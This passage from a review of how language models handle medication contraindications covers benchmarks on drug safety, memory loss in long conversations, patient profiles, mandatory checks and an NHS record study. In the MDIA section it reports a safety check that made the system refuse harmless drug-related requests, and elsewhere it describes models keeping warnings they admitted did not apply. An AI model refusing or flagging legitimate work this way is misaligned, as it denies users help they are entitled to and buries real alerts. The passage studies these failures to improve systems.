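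Du and colleagues then asked Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model, whether particular drugs were contraindicated for particular patients, and varied what the model received. Each score below is the mean of its accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases, so guessing would give 50%.

| Information given to the model | Illness shown by laboratory results | Illness described in a radiology report |
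|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coded record | 50.7% | 49.6% |
| Record plus results and reports | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Record plus the drug's full list of contraindications | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| All of these | 63.6% | 75.1% |

When given all the information it needed, the model scored 75.1% on questions where a radiology report described the illness, but only 63.6% on those where laboratory results showed it. This is probably because a report usually names the illness, while the model has to interpret laboratory values. The two sets of questions also involved different illnesses and drugs, so other differences may have contributed.

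In the second and third rows, providing either the patient data or the drug's contraindications without the other hardly improved the score. Retrieving a drug label, the remedy discussed in the previous section, would therefore do little for a patient whose kidney disease appears in the record only as a number.

Rules like those that find gaps in problem lists could add "probable impaired kidney function" to the prompt whenever creatinine is above 2.0. This works for laboratory thresholds but not for conditions such as frailty, which doctors describe in notes. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026), a rule-based check found none of the true risks in special groups such as frail older patients and those with kidney impairment, because the relevant facts were in notes and laboratory reports. A system that included a language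 model found most of these risks. It also raised false alarms, particularly about whether a drug suited the patient's diagnosis, and only 46% of its warnings of that kind were correct.

### Effective but unsafe: an older test

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,443 invented conversations between a doctor and a patient. Each conversation contains a fact that makes a drug unsafe, and the model then chooses one of three drugs. One drug is unrelated to the patient's complaint, one would treat it but is unsafe for this patient, and one is effective and safe.

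On the 1,063 cases with a contraindicating illness or condition, the models averaged 44.17%. On the 1,380 cases with a drug interaction, they averaged 28.18%, below the 33% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 did best on both, with 59.27% and 38.12%.

A model that ruled out the unrelated drug and guessed between the other two would score 50%. The models scored 28%, so they must have favoured a wrong answer, almost certainly the effective but unsafe drug. Perhaps they matched a drug to the complaint without checking it against the patient's other medicines. Zhao and colleagues also built each conversation around the unsafe drug, so the symptoms may fit it better than the safe one.

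Some of the "safe" answers may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues made the closed-world assumption again, counting a drug as safe if their database listed no conflict with the patient's condition or medicines. If the database listed an interaction between simvastatin and clarithromycin but omitted the one with erythromycin, a related antibiotic that also raises simvastatin levels, a model would be marked correct for choosing erythromycin. GPT-4 scored the cases for quality, including whether the safe answer was really safe, yet it chose that answer in only 30.36% of the interaction cases when it took the test. Either GPT-4 was much better at marking than at answering, or some of the answers need to be rechecked.

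Zhao and colleagues also claim in the abstract that models struggle especially when a risk is implied rather than stated. Their study included both kinds of risk but didn't test this claim separately, because it reported scores only by medical department and by whether the danger was a contraindication or an interaction. They infer the claim from the lower scores on interactions, but those scores could have other causes.

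### Does a different patient get a different answer?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a patient's details by removing them and seeing if its answer changes. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,001 invented prescriptions for 87 common drugs. Each came with a profile of 20 items, such as allergies, kidney function, pregnancy and current medicines, and the model had to determine whether the prescription was safe.

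For models without special training, removing the profile hardly changed the verdicts. The models differed mainly in how readily they flagged any prescription, safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B, for example, flagged 95.8% of the unsafe prescriptions but also 47.7% of the safe ones. Some models scored well above chance, so if the profile made little difference, the wording of the cases must have revealed some of the answers.

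Khosravi and colleagues then trained the models on worked examples that linked each danger to the profile item that caused it. On drugs it had not seen in training, Qwen3-8B now flagged 97.4% of unsafe prescriptions and only 16.0% of safe ones. Models trained in the same way but without profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points less accurate, so the profile mattered once a model had learned to use it.

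All the models in the study were fairly small open models, mostly with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the profiles were tidy, complete tables. False alarms persisted on real patients' data, partly because the models had learned from the simple invented profiles to associate detail with danger. The training may also have made the models somewhat too cautious about allergies. Khosravi and colleagues' example of a danger that models miss is a cephalosporin for a patient allergic to penicillin, but many of those combinations are safe (see the first section).

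A model that uses a patient's details should also withdraw warnings that don't apply. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on cases where changing a detail changes whether a safety rule applies. One rule says to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. One question describes a 73-year-old whose clearance is 52 and asks which painkiller needs a lower dose because of the patient's kidneys; the correct answer is none of them.

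The models were better at applying such rules than at setting them aside when they were not relevant. They often kept a warning even after stating that the condition for it was absent. Such a model may look safe in a test that includes only dangerous prescriptions, because its warnings happen to be right. Its users would still get many false alarms, which would affect their attention as described in the first section.

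### Allergies lost from long conversations

A patient may mention an allergy to an assistant on Monday and ask for advice about an infection on Friday. The assistant can take the allergy into account only if the allergy is still in its memory.

A model stores intermediate results for every word of a conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each reply. On a phone, the size of this store soon becomes a problem. For one small model, a month of conversation takes up 5.7 gigabytes, more than the compressed model itself. Software can save space by discarding the parts that seem least important, but it has to choose them before the user asks the next question.

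For *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds, mostly about reminders, weather and shopping. In each, the user mentions two important facts in passing, such as an allergy, a medicine or an emergency contact, and asks about them at the end. With full memory, the model recalled 97% of the facts. When the software kept only 20% of that memory, recall fell to between 0% and 1% with all five compression methods. These figures combine six kinds of fact, so they aren't specific to allergies.

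Earlier tests had made compression look much safer because they let the software see the final question before deciding what to discard, whereas a real assistant must decide without knowing what it will be asked later. When the software could see the question, the two best methods preserved 83% and 87% of the facts in the same conversations.

So little survived because the memory limit left few blocks for the middle of the conversation. Each conversation filled about 161 blocks of memory, and a 20% limit kept 32. The software reserved about 25 of those for the start of the conversation and the most recent messages, leaving about seven for everything else. The best method ranked the blocks containing the important fact between 16th and 59th, which was above average but well outside the top seven. Recall rose to 43% when the software kept 40% of the store and to 96.5% when it kept 80%, but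 compression at 80% saved very little space.

When the model failed to recall a fact, it asked the user for it again in 196 of 198 cases, and it never made up a different drug. Zhu and colleagues tested only small models, and they warn that this behavior comes from the model and that the compression does not guarantee it.

In another test, the same model was asked to write down lasting facts in a separate list, which the software added to the later question. This recovered the fact in 51% of cases. In the rest, the fact was lost because the model had not noticed that the allergy was worth recording and so never wrote it down.

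Facts can also disappear without any compression. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a widely used testing script that passes only the user's last message to the model. The script discarded earlier messages in 115 of the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional, a set from OpenAI based on clinicians' conversations. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that passing on the full conversation raised their system's score by about six percentage points. The same mistake in a real assistant would discard an allergy mentioned one message earlier.

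Models can confuse the details of a conversation even when all of it is available to them. *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 400 medical conversations with an average of 22 rounds. The best, GPT-5 set to high effort, answered 59.75% correctly. In one example, the user discusses several people's symptoms and the model later mixes them up. The scores are low partly because the reviewers selected questions that several models got wrong.

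### A permanent patient profile

Mixing people up is a common problem in assistants that store notes about past conversations. *MedGraph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 wrong answers from five such systems. In 108 cases, the notes retrieved for the question included someone else's health facts, such as a father's medicines. In 24, the notes contained an outdated fact or did not make clear which version was current. In 18, they lacked a safety fact that the answer depended on. One system had recorded a patient's allergy to the antibiotic co-trimoxazole but did not retrieve it for a later question about antibiotics.

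These systems search their notes for passages that resemble the question. That is a poor way to find a contraindication, because "What can I take for my sinus infection?" has little in common with "I came out in a rash after penicillin".

MedGraph, an alternative memory system, uses a language model to extract dated facts after each conversation and label each with the person it concerns. It builds a patient profile from these facts and adds every recorded allergy, contraindication, interaction and major past operation or bleed to every question, whether or not it seems relevant. This is similar to repeating the allergy list in RxEval, except that MedGraph also has to compile the list.

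Zhang and colleagues tested MedGraph on 967 questions about ten invented patients. For 89 of these questions, they could identify the safety fact that the answer required. That fact was missing from the model's input in 1.1% of these cases when MedGraph included the profile, and in 49.4% when they removed it. In the five other systems, the fact was missing in 38.2% to 80.9% of cases.

The answers improved much less. On 180 questions that depended on safety information, accuracy was 60.4% with the profile and 56.0% without it. The profile almost solved the problem of getting the fact to the model, but the model still answered about two in five questions wrong. Some of those errors may have been unrelated to the safety fact. Still, a developer who measured only whether the fact reached the model would greatly overestimate how much the profile improves the answers.

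MedGraph's permanent profile never drops a safety fact, so an allergy that a specialist later disproves stays in every prompt, just as false penicillin labels stay in hospital records. Marking the allergy as "refuted", as FHIR allows, would avoid this. The test used invented conversations in Chinese, and Zhang and colleagues have not validated the system for clinical use.

### A mandatory check before the answer

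A model may ignore an allergy in its input, so a developer can require it to compare the drug with the patient's details before it answers. MDIA, a system from the company TietAI, passes each question through a series of language models with different jobs. Before it drafts a document such as a prescription or a discharge handout, it must check the drugs against the patient information it has.

The check uses a short table of dangerous combinations, including isotretinoin in pregnancy, anti-inflammatory painkillers in a patient with stomach bleeding, and loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, in someone with a fever. If a user asks the system to translate instructions to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C, it can refuse, or it can translate them and add a warning in the patient's language.

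Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that the check raised MDIA's score on HealthBench Professional by 2.2 percentage points overall and by 5.0 points on tasks designed to provoke unsafe answers. But when they applied it to every task, the score on a sample of 50 fell by 13.8 points. The system had started refusing harmless requests that mentioned a drug, such as educational questions or requests for help answering a colleague who believes that vaccines cause autism. They therefore limited the check to documents that contain instructions to take or give a drug.

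The exact figures are uncertain. A score on all 525 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, as large as the overall gain. On 50 tasks the standard error is about 7 points, and another change that seemed to add 3.4 points on 50 tasks lowered the score by 2.5 on the full set. The drop of 13.8 points is large enough that the false refusals were probably a real problem. The benchmark also scores the general quality of answers, so it doesn't measure what share of dangerous drugs the check caught or how many safe ones it blocked. Both authors work for the company that makes the system.

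Such a check covers only the combinations in its short table, and the model has to notice any others unaided. A larger table would catch more but would also bring back the false alarms of hospital software. The scope is at least easier to define for a prescribing system than for a general assistant, because every order needs checking, while a general assistant also gets requests unrelated to medicine.

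How a model performs the check also matters. In a further experiment, Khosravi and colleagues trained their models to write an assessment before giving a verdict. The assessment covered the drug's rules, how the patient's details relate to them, and the evidence for each type of risk. With this training, Qwen3-8B flagged 9.7% of safe prescriptions, down from 16.0%, and still caught 97.4% of unsafe ones. Supplying a ready-made check in the prompt did not have the same effect. The best of the trained models still missed about 2% to 4% of unsafe prescriptions and flagged 7% to 12% of safe ones.

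A model may fail to follow an instruction to perform a check. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic assistant for clinics with few resources, therefore enforces one of its limits in ordinary code. A program screens the clinician's message before it reaches the model and blocks requests for drug doses. It blocks a message only if it detects both a request and a hazardous subject, so that it won't reject a note that a patient received 500 mg of ceftriaxone that morning. It handled all 21 test messages correctly, refusing nine and allowing twelve, but this was a very small test.

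The same approach could make a contraindication check unavoidable. Code can block every order until it has compared the drug with the coded allergy list, whatever the model has written. The model would still have to check for facts in notes and for illnesses that appear only as laboratory results. Code can require the model to assess these but can't ensure that the assessment is correct.

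## When the fact is missing: asking, declining or assuming

The remedies in the previous section work on facts that are already somewhere in the model's input. Suppose instead that a new patient has a chest infection, an AI system is drafting a prescription for amoxicillin, and the patient's allergy field is blank. As the section on missing records explained, the system can't tell whether anyone asked. It has five options:

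- ask the patient about earlier reactions to antibiotics
- look elsewhere, for example in the family doctor's record or in old letters
- give conditional advice, such as "take amoxicillin unless you have ever reacted to a penicillin"
- pass the case to a doctor or pharmacist
- proceed as if the patient had no allergy

Conditional advice is quick, but it leaves the check to the patient, who may not know that the Augmentin that once gave them a rash contains a penicillin. It also works only in conversation, because a pharmacy can't fill a conditional prescription. Passing the case to a doctor delays treatment, and the doctor may have the same blank field. Proceeding without the fact relies on the closed-world assumption again. Most people tolerate penicillin, so a test that scores only the final prescription will hardly penalise this.

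### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs:

ask if p × q × H > c

Here *p* is the chance that the patient has a contraindication missing from the record, and *q* is the chance that asking reveals it if it exists. *H* is the harm avoided by finding out, which is the average harm the drug would do to such a patient minus any harm from the next-best treatment. The burden of asking, *c*, includes the time it takes and the consequences of wrong answers.

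*H* and *c* need the same unit, so the time taken by one short question counts as 1 unit. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Amoxicillin and penicillin allergy | Ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis |
|---|---|---|
| p | 2% | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |
| q | 70% | 90% |
| H | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| p × q × H | 28 | 0.225 |
| c | 5 | 1 |
| Ask? | Yes | No |

For the amoxicillin question, *c* is 5 units because some patients will report an allergy they don't have. If 8% do so, and each loses 50 units by getting a worse antibiotic, false reports add 4 units to the 1 for time. The question is still clearly worth asking. The break-even value of *p* is *c* / (*q* × *H*), or about 0.36%, so the system should ask if more than one patient in 280 has an unrecorded penicillin allergy.

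Myasthenia gravis, the muscle disease that ciprofloxacin can worsen, is so rare that asking every patient about it isn't worth the time. But if a patient mentions drooping eyelids and double vision, *p* might rise to 1 in 100. The expected benefit would then be 45 units, so the system should ask.

One general question can also cover many rare illnesses. Suppose a drug has 50 contraindications as rare and as harmful as this one, and "Do you have any long-term illnesses?" reveals each half as often as a specific question would. The expected benefit of asking that one question is 50 × 0.00005 × 0.45 × 5,000, or about 5.6 units. Fifty specific questions would bring a benefit of about 11 units but impose a burden of 50 units.

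The same rule applies to looking for the fact elsewhere, which has its own *q* and *c*. Margaret McNaughton denied having a penicillin allergy, but the hospital's portal listed one, so spending a minute opening the portal was worth far more than asking her another question.

### The questions models leave out

*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) collected mistakes from simulated consultations in which language models played both doctor and patient. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the consultations, used the low marks to identify 7,010 mistakes, and rewrote each one as a single message from a patient. The researchers sent every message to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a mistake as recurring if either model repeated it. If neither did, the software could write a harder version of the message and try again.

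Overall, 3,390 of the mistakes (48.4%) recurred. The share was higher for mistakes about contraindications (524 of 791, or 66.2%) and medication safety (206 of 283, or 72.8%). The second attempts and the either-model rule both push these figures up, so they are not error rates for ordinary use. The categories also combine failures to ask with failures to use what the patient had said. In one consultation, the patient mentioned taking ibuprofen, but the model playing the doctor proposed an antidepressant such as sertraline and said there were no major interactions. Together the two drugs raise the risk of gut bleeding.

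Medical experts confirmed 211 of the recurring mistakes, and the researchers tested 12 models on them. GPT-5.2 did best, avoiding 53%, and Mistral Large did worst, avoiding 13%. Only a few of the 211 are purely about failing to ask before recommending or assessing a drug:

| What the simulated doctor had failed to ask about | Models that avoided the mistake, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Drug allergies, before suggesting an antidepressant | 12 |
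| Other prescriptions, over-the-counter medicines and supplements | 2 (GPT-5, GPT-5.2) |
| Kidney and liver disease, before assessing doses | 2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1) |
| Full history, including age, illnesses, medicines and allergies, before discussing epilepsy drugs | 2 (GPT-5, GPT-5.2) |
| Over-the-counter painkillers, herbal remedies and alcohol, before suggesting an antidepressant | 0 |

The models seem to have learned to ask the standard allergy question better than to ask what else the patient takes. That would be unfortunate, because over-the-counter and herbal products are the most likely to be missing from the record.

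Each row is a single message with one reply per model, though, so a model that would have asked in its next message would have failed. A model could also pass without asking anything, because the marking rules accepted a reply that recommended no treatment and firmly referred the patient to a clinician. Every mistake entered the set because GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had repeated it, so at least one of these two models failed the allergy item in the first round and then passed it in the second.

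### How much is missing

A model may detect that information is missing and still ask for too little. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026), using 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and a guessing game. Outside the guessing game, they removed one to four facts from each problem, so they knew the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer. The model could request one fact per turn and had to decide when to stop.

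On the logic problems, models almost never answered that nothing was missing (0.6% of the time). But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to name the missing facts without being told how many there were, no model identified the exact pair in more than 40% of problems.

With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash gathered enough information in only 40.5% of the logic problems, yet it answered 67.5% correctly. The answers were true or false, so a guess had a good chance of being right. GPT-5 gathered enough in 95.5%, but in 81.5% it also went on asking after it had enough. (Acting too soon also caused errors in a test on NHS patients' records, which the next section describes.)

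The medical problems came from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. The table gives the share of final decisions that were correct when the researchers withheld the last fact or the last four facts on the path to a decision.

| Model | One fact missing | Four facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.0% | 56.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B (a small open model) | 43.6% | 36.6% |

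Gemini 3 Flash did best here, even though it often stopped too early on logic puzzles. Results on those puzzles are therefore a poor guide to which model will ask the right medical questions, although every model in the table did worse when more facts were missing.

Models that asked questions in the right order also made better decisions, even compared with models that eventually collected all the same facts. In the tree for pelvic pain, the doctor first needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic, because that determines which examination comes next. Allergy questions have a similar order. The first is whether the patient has ever reacted to an antibiotic, followed by which one, what happened and how long ago.

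Huang and colleagues also show why a model's final answers are a poor measure of how well it asks questions. They gave Qwen3-30B, an open model, only the opening information from multiple-choice medical exam cases, without letting it ask questions. It still answered 58% correctly, compared with 86% when it had the whole case. Guessing would score even higher in a test of allergy checks. In the invented amoxicillin example, a system that never asked would be right to prescribe for 98% of patients.

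The study gives a system the same mark for over-questioning whether it asks one more ten-second question after it has enough information or orders an unnecessary invasive test. GPT-5's 81.5% would be a serious fault if each extra request were for a biopsy, but probably not if each were a question like "Do you take anything from the health food shop?"

### More information and enough information

In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (October 2026) examined whether models stop asking early because they mistake having more information for having enough. By their definition, information is enough when no missing fact could change the decision.

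They used medical scoring systems, where a computer can check this exactly. One, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the three missing facts can't change the result. Now take a patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are missing. Three facts are known instead of two, but the total could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so the result is still open. In general, if *S*min and *S*max are the lowest and highest totals still possible and θ is the threshold, the available facts are enough when

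*S*min ≥ θ or *S*max < θ

Absolute contraindications fit this scheme if each one counts as one point and the threshold is 1. A single known contraindication is then enough to refuse a drug with certainty. If penicillin has already given the patient anaphylaxis, the system can rule out amoxicillin without asking about glandular fever. But to be certain that a drug is safe, it would have to exclude every contraindication, and no consultation does that. The system can therefore approve a drug only on the balance of probabilities, which is why it needs something like the asking rule.

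Watanabe and colleagues built 120 pairs of cases from 15 scoring systems. One case in each pair contained enough information and the other did not, and the model had to choose the one that did. They then added one relevant fact to the insufficient case that still left it insufficient. This and other variations, such as adding irrelevant text, brought the test to 1,080 pairs. "Reasoning" in the table means the model worked through the problem at length before answering.

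| Model | Errors on original pairs | Errors with a relevant fact added to the insufficient case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 34.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5, maximum reasoning | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reasoning | 34.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Two other Qwen models showed the same pattern. This suggests that models tend to mistake more information for enough information, and that reasoning reduces the errors without removing the tendency. GPT-5.5 with maximum reasoning may be an exception, since its increase was only four pairs out of 120 and could be chance. The extra length of the case doesn't explain the effect, because irrelevant text of the same length made the models less likely to choose the case containing it when they were not reasoning.

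If this carries over to prescribing, a detailed patient profile that lacks only the allergies may be more dangerous than a sparse one, because the model is less likely to detect that it needs to ask. The study doesn't show this directly, though, because the models compared two short cases side by side and did not take patient histories or decide when to stop.

### Deciding, asking or passing the case on

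A developer could explicitly allow the model to ask for a missing fact or defer to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 50 invented patients. Each model was given every patient four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available evidence, for a total of 200 situations. It could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician, and it was not told how much evidence was hidden. The task was diagnosis rather than prescribing, but the same choice arises when an allergy field is blank.

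The three models in the study did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of it, and in 50% even when it had all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini did. GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off, while the other two ran on their default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

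The facts Qwen asked for may have made it more likely to diagnose than random facts would have, but there is no sign that they made its diagnoses more accurate. When Qwen asked a question, it picked one fact from a list of those still hidden, and then had to diagnose or defer. The researchers repeated each of these 105 cases with a fact chosen at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after its own choice and 57.1% after the random one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Of those diagnoses, 64.8% were right after its own choice and 66.7% after the random one.

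Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, diagnosing or abstaining, and it gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. The percentages in the paper imply that when Qwen could also ask, correct diagnoses fell to 78 and wrong ones only to 30. Qwen got the diagnosis right or deferred in 14 of the 32 cases it had previously got wrong, but it lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses and made new errors elsewhere.

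That looks like a bad tradeoff, but it depends on what happens to the cases the model defers. A clinician may well diagnose them correctly, in which case the downside is the clinician's time and the patient's wait. The study has no reference answers for when a model *should* defer, so it can't show how many of the lost diagnoses were justified by caution. Still, its results make it doubtful that adding an "ask" option is enough by itself to make a system safer.

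### Should a system always ask?

The argument for always asking is that a question takes seconds and a missed allergy can kill. It seems right for allergies relevant to the drug. In the invented example, the benefit of asking was more than five times the downside, even after counting false reports.

It is weaker as a general policy, first because patients can be wrong about their allergies, as McNaughton was. Many more report a penicillin allergy that they don't have. Asking everyone who reports an allergy what happened can help with these false reports. In the amoxicillin example, this would take at most 1 unit per patient and would save 2 if the answers exposed half of the false reports. A follow-up question doesn't help if the patient has forgotten the reaction altogether, so a system that asks still needs to search the record.

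Asking questions takes time, which is a bigger problem in an emergency. Two of the mistakes that Proniakin and colleagues collected involve asking at the wrong moment. In the first, a patient was having more seizures after abruptly stopping diazepam, a sedative that also prevents seizures, and the simulated doctor kept asking questions instead of starting treatment. In the second, a patient with diabetes had worsening seizures and confusion, and the simulated doctor took a long history before asking about emergency seizure medicine or checking for low blood sugar. Seven of the 12 models avoided the first mistake, and only GPT-5 avoided the second.

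Even outside emergencies, patients faced with forty questions may start to answer "no" without thinking, as doctors close alerts without reading them. Each extra question would then lower *q* for all the others. This is a guess, but if it is right, the questions with the largest expected benefit should come first.

Some questions can't change the decision. If the patient's kidney function already rules out a drug, asking about a rare allergy to it only delays the search for an alternative. A prescribing system should probably ask every patient general questions about allergies, long-term illnesses and other medicines, explicitly mentioning over-the-counter and herbal products. It would then ask specific questions only if the drug and the earlier answers make them worthwhile.

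### Questions fixed in advance

The models in these studies chose their own questions. A developer can instead fix the questions in a written procedure, as Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026) did in *Medication counseling with large language models*. Their prototype advises customers on emergency contraceptive pills. Finnish pharmacies sell these pills without a prescription, but the law requires them to give advice about them. The researchers divided this conversation into 35 goals and sub-goals, such as checking how long ago the customer had sex, checking for contraindications and explaining side effects.

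The procedure is a file that lists every step with its goal, its risk on a scale from 1 to 5, a rule for confirming that it succeeded, what to do if it fails, and the next step. Three language-model agents share the work:

1. The first talks to the customer and follows the file.
2. The second turns the customer's words into the terms used in a table of contraindications. A customer might mention coeliac disease, for example, which the table covers under "severe malabsorption disorder".
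3. The third looks up which pills are still safe.

The table also determines the follow-up questions. It lists asthma as a contraindication only for people who take glucocorticoids, a type of steroid, so if a customer mentions asthma, the system should ask about steroids. Some of the pills contain lactose, so the system should ask a lactose-intolerant customer how severe the intolerance is. It should also ask about breastfeeding, which customers might not think to mention. In effect, the designers have decided in advance which questions are worth asking for this one medicine. They hope to add other medicines with only a new procedure and table for each.

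Sabel and colleagues report what they noticed while building the system but no test results, so its error rate is unknown. In an early version, a customer's word sometimes matched several entries, such as potato starch and corn starch, and the agent picked the first one or none. The researchers added a search tool that returns all close matches, so the agent can ask which one the customer means. The tool also tolerates spelling mistakes such as "astma", but in a system covering more drugs, this tolerance could confuse penicillin with penicillamine, the mix-up behind the English safety alert.

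They also found that an agent with too many jobs gave worse answers, so they divided the work among three agents. A more serious problem was that the model could skip a step, while sounding confident, when the conversation departed from the procedure. Ordinary code, like the dose filter in Aletheia, could prevent this by withholding any recommendation until the customer has answered every required question, although it couldn't ensure that the answers were true.

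The researchers advise against using the system without supervision at first. They suggest it could produce a summary of how it chose the pills, for a pharmacist to check at the till.

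## Tests on real patients' records

Most of the tests described so far used invented patients. Those that used real records usually gave the model a list of drugs to choose from, as RxEval did, or asked only about interactions, as did the studies of ChatGPT-5 in intensive care and Katana AI in surgery. A clinician reviewing a patient's medicines has no such list and has to work out whether anything is wrong, what it is and what to do about it.

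In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model this open-ended task, using patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. Several of the researchers work for i.AI, an AI team in the UK government.

### How the NHS study worked

The region's data covers 2,125,549 adults. The researchers turned each patient's data into a dated list of diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, hospital stays and measurements such as blood pressure. The list contained only coded entries, without the notes doctors write during appointments, although a few prescriptions seem to have come with a short comment. The median patient had 666 recorded events at their family doctor's practice, so the list could still be very long.

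The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The patient data had to stay in a secure computing environment, so the researchers needed a model they could run inside it. The model had no access to the British National Formulary or any other reference. For each patient, it listed the problems it found, gave the evidence for each, and proposed a plan, such as stopping a drug.

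The researchers selected 300 patients, who had far more risky prescriptions than a random sample would:

- 100 had triggered a prescribing-safety rule, for example by receiving a beta-blocker (a type of heart drug that includes propranolol) despite having asthma.
- 100 had triggered no rule but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and number of recent events.
- 100 had triggered no rule and came from the wider population. The model had flagged half of them in an earlier pass.

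One clinician with expertise in medicines safety then reviewed each patient's record alongside the model's answer. The clinician marked each problem the model had reported as right or wrong, noted any it had missed, and judged the plan. The data for 23 patients was too poor or sparse to judge, which left 277.

The researchers needed a human reviewer because the coded records did not contain reliable answers. They had first looked at past medication reviews by NHS staff, but in the three months after a review, the rate of medication changes was almost the same whether staff had coded a problem (30.8%) or none (30.2%).

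### From 100% to 47%

The reviewer found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients and none in the other 71. The researchers scored the model's answers at three levels, and counted a patient at the next level only if the model's answer for that patient passed the one before.

| What the model had to do | Patients counted | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a patient who has a problem | 206 with a problem | 206 (100%) |
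| Name all of the patient's problems and no false ones | The same 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| Propose a fully correct plan | The 121 who passed the level above | 71 (58.7%) |
| Leave a patient without a problem unflagged | 71 without a problem | 59 (83.1%) |

The top and bottom rows show the study's headline sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 83.1%. The model's answer was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (71 + 59), or 46.9%. Among the 206 who had a problem, it was fully correct for only 34%.

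Most of the other answers were partly right. The answers for 85 patients failed the second level. Of these, 57 mixed real and false problems, and 28 listed only real problems but left something out. Of the 50 imperfect plans at the third level, the reviewer judged 46 partly correct and four wrong.

A patient with three problems counted as a success if the model found one of them, so the 100% is not the share of contraindications the model found. The prescribing-safety rules give a better estimate of that share. The researchers discarded two of their ten rules because of programming errors. Six of the remaining eight concern a drug that an illness or another drug makes unsafe, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient with a stomach ulcer. The other two concern methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, given without folic acid or without liver tests.

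The reviewer agreed that a rule had identified a real problem in 52 patients (51 according to another table in the paper). The model flagged all 52 but identified the problem behind the rule in only 43 (83%). In the other nine, it flagged a different problem, and a doctor who dealt only with that would have left the original danger in place. When the model did identify the problem behind the rule, its plan was right in 40 of 43 cases, much better than on the whole sample, probably because clear-cut contraindications need less judgement about what to do.

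The rules also had weaknesses. The reviewer agreed with only 51 of the 73 rule alerts in the sample, and with six of the ten about beta-blockers in asthma. But in 20 of the 22 cases where the reviewer disagreed, they found another problem that needed action.

The researchers also estimated that, in the general population, the model would flag about 46% of adults and 90% of those flags would be correct. Somebody would have to review nearly a million patients in this region alone. The estimate implies that about four in ten adults need a change to their treatment or monitoring, which is surprisingly high. The reviewer may have had a low threshold for calling something a problem, or the model's answers may have influenced the reviewer's verdicts.

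### Wrong answers from correct facts

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and grouped them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident when facts were uncertain | 51 | Stopping a heart drug without knowing why the patient takes it |
| Guideline did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old who had come off them nine months earlier |
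| Misunderstood how UK healthcare works | 30 | Treating two strengths of one tablet, taken together to make up the dose, as a duplicate |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Stating that Monomil XL, an angina drug, contains the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Right aim, unsafe way of getting there | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

The researchers attribute 153 of the errors to failures of contextual reasoning and a minority, 25, to factual mistakes, a ratio of about six to one. The exact ratio depends on how they classified errors that could fit either group. For example, the model advised stopping the antidepressant amitriptyline at once, although the patient needed to reduce it over several weeks. They counted this as a contextual failure, but it could equally be a gap in drug knowledge. The "too confident" group also includes nine patients for whom the model overlooked a specific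 danger, such as methotrexate without folic acid. If those nine and the four cases of stopping a drug too abruptly counted as factual errors, the ratio would fall to 140 to 38, or nearly four to one.

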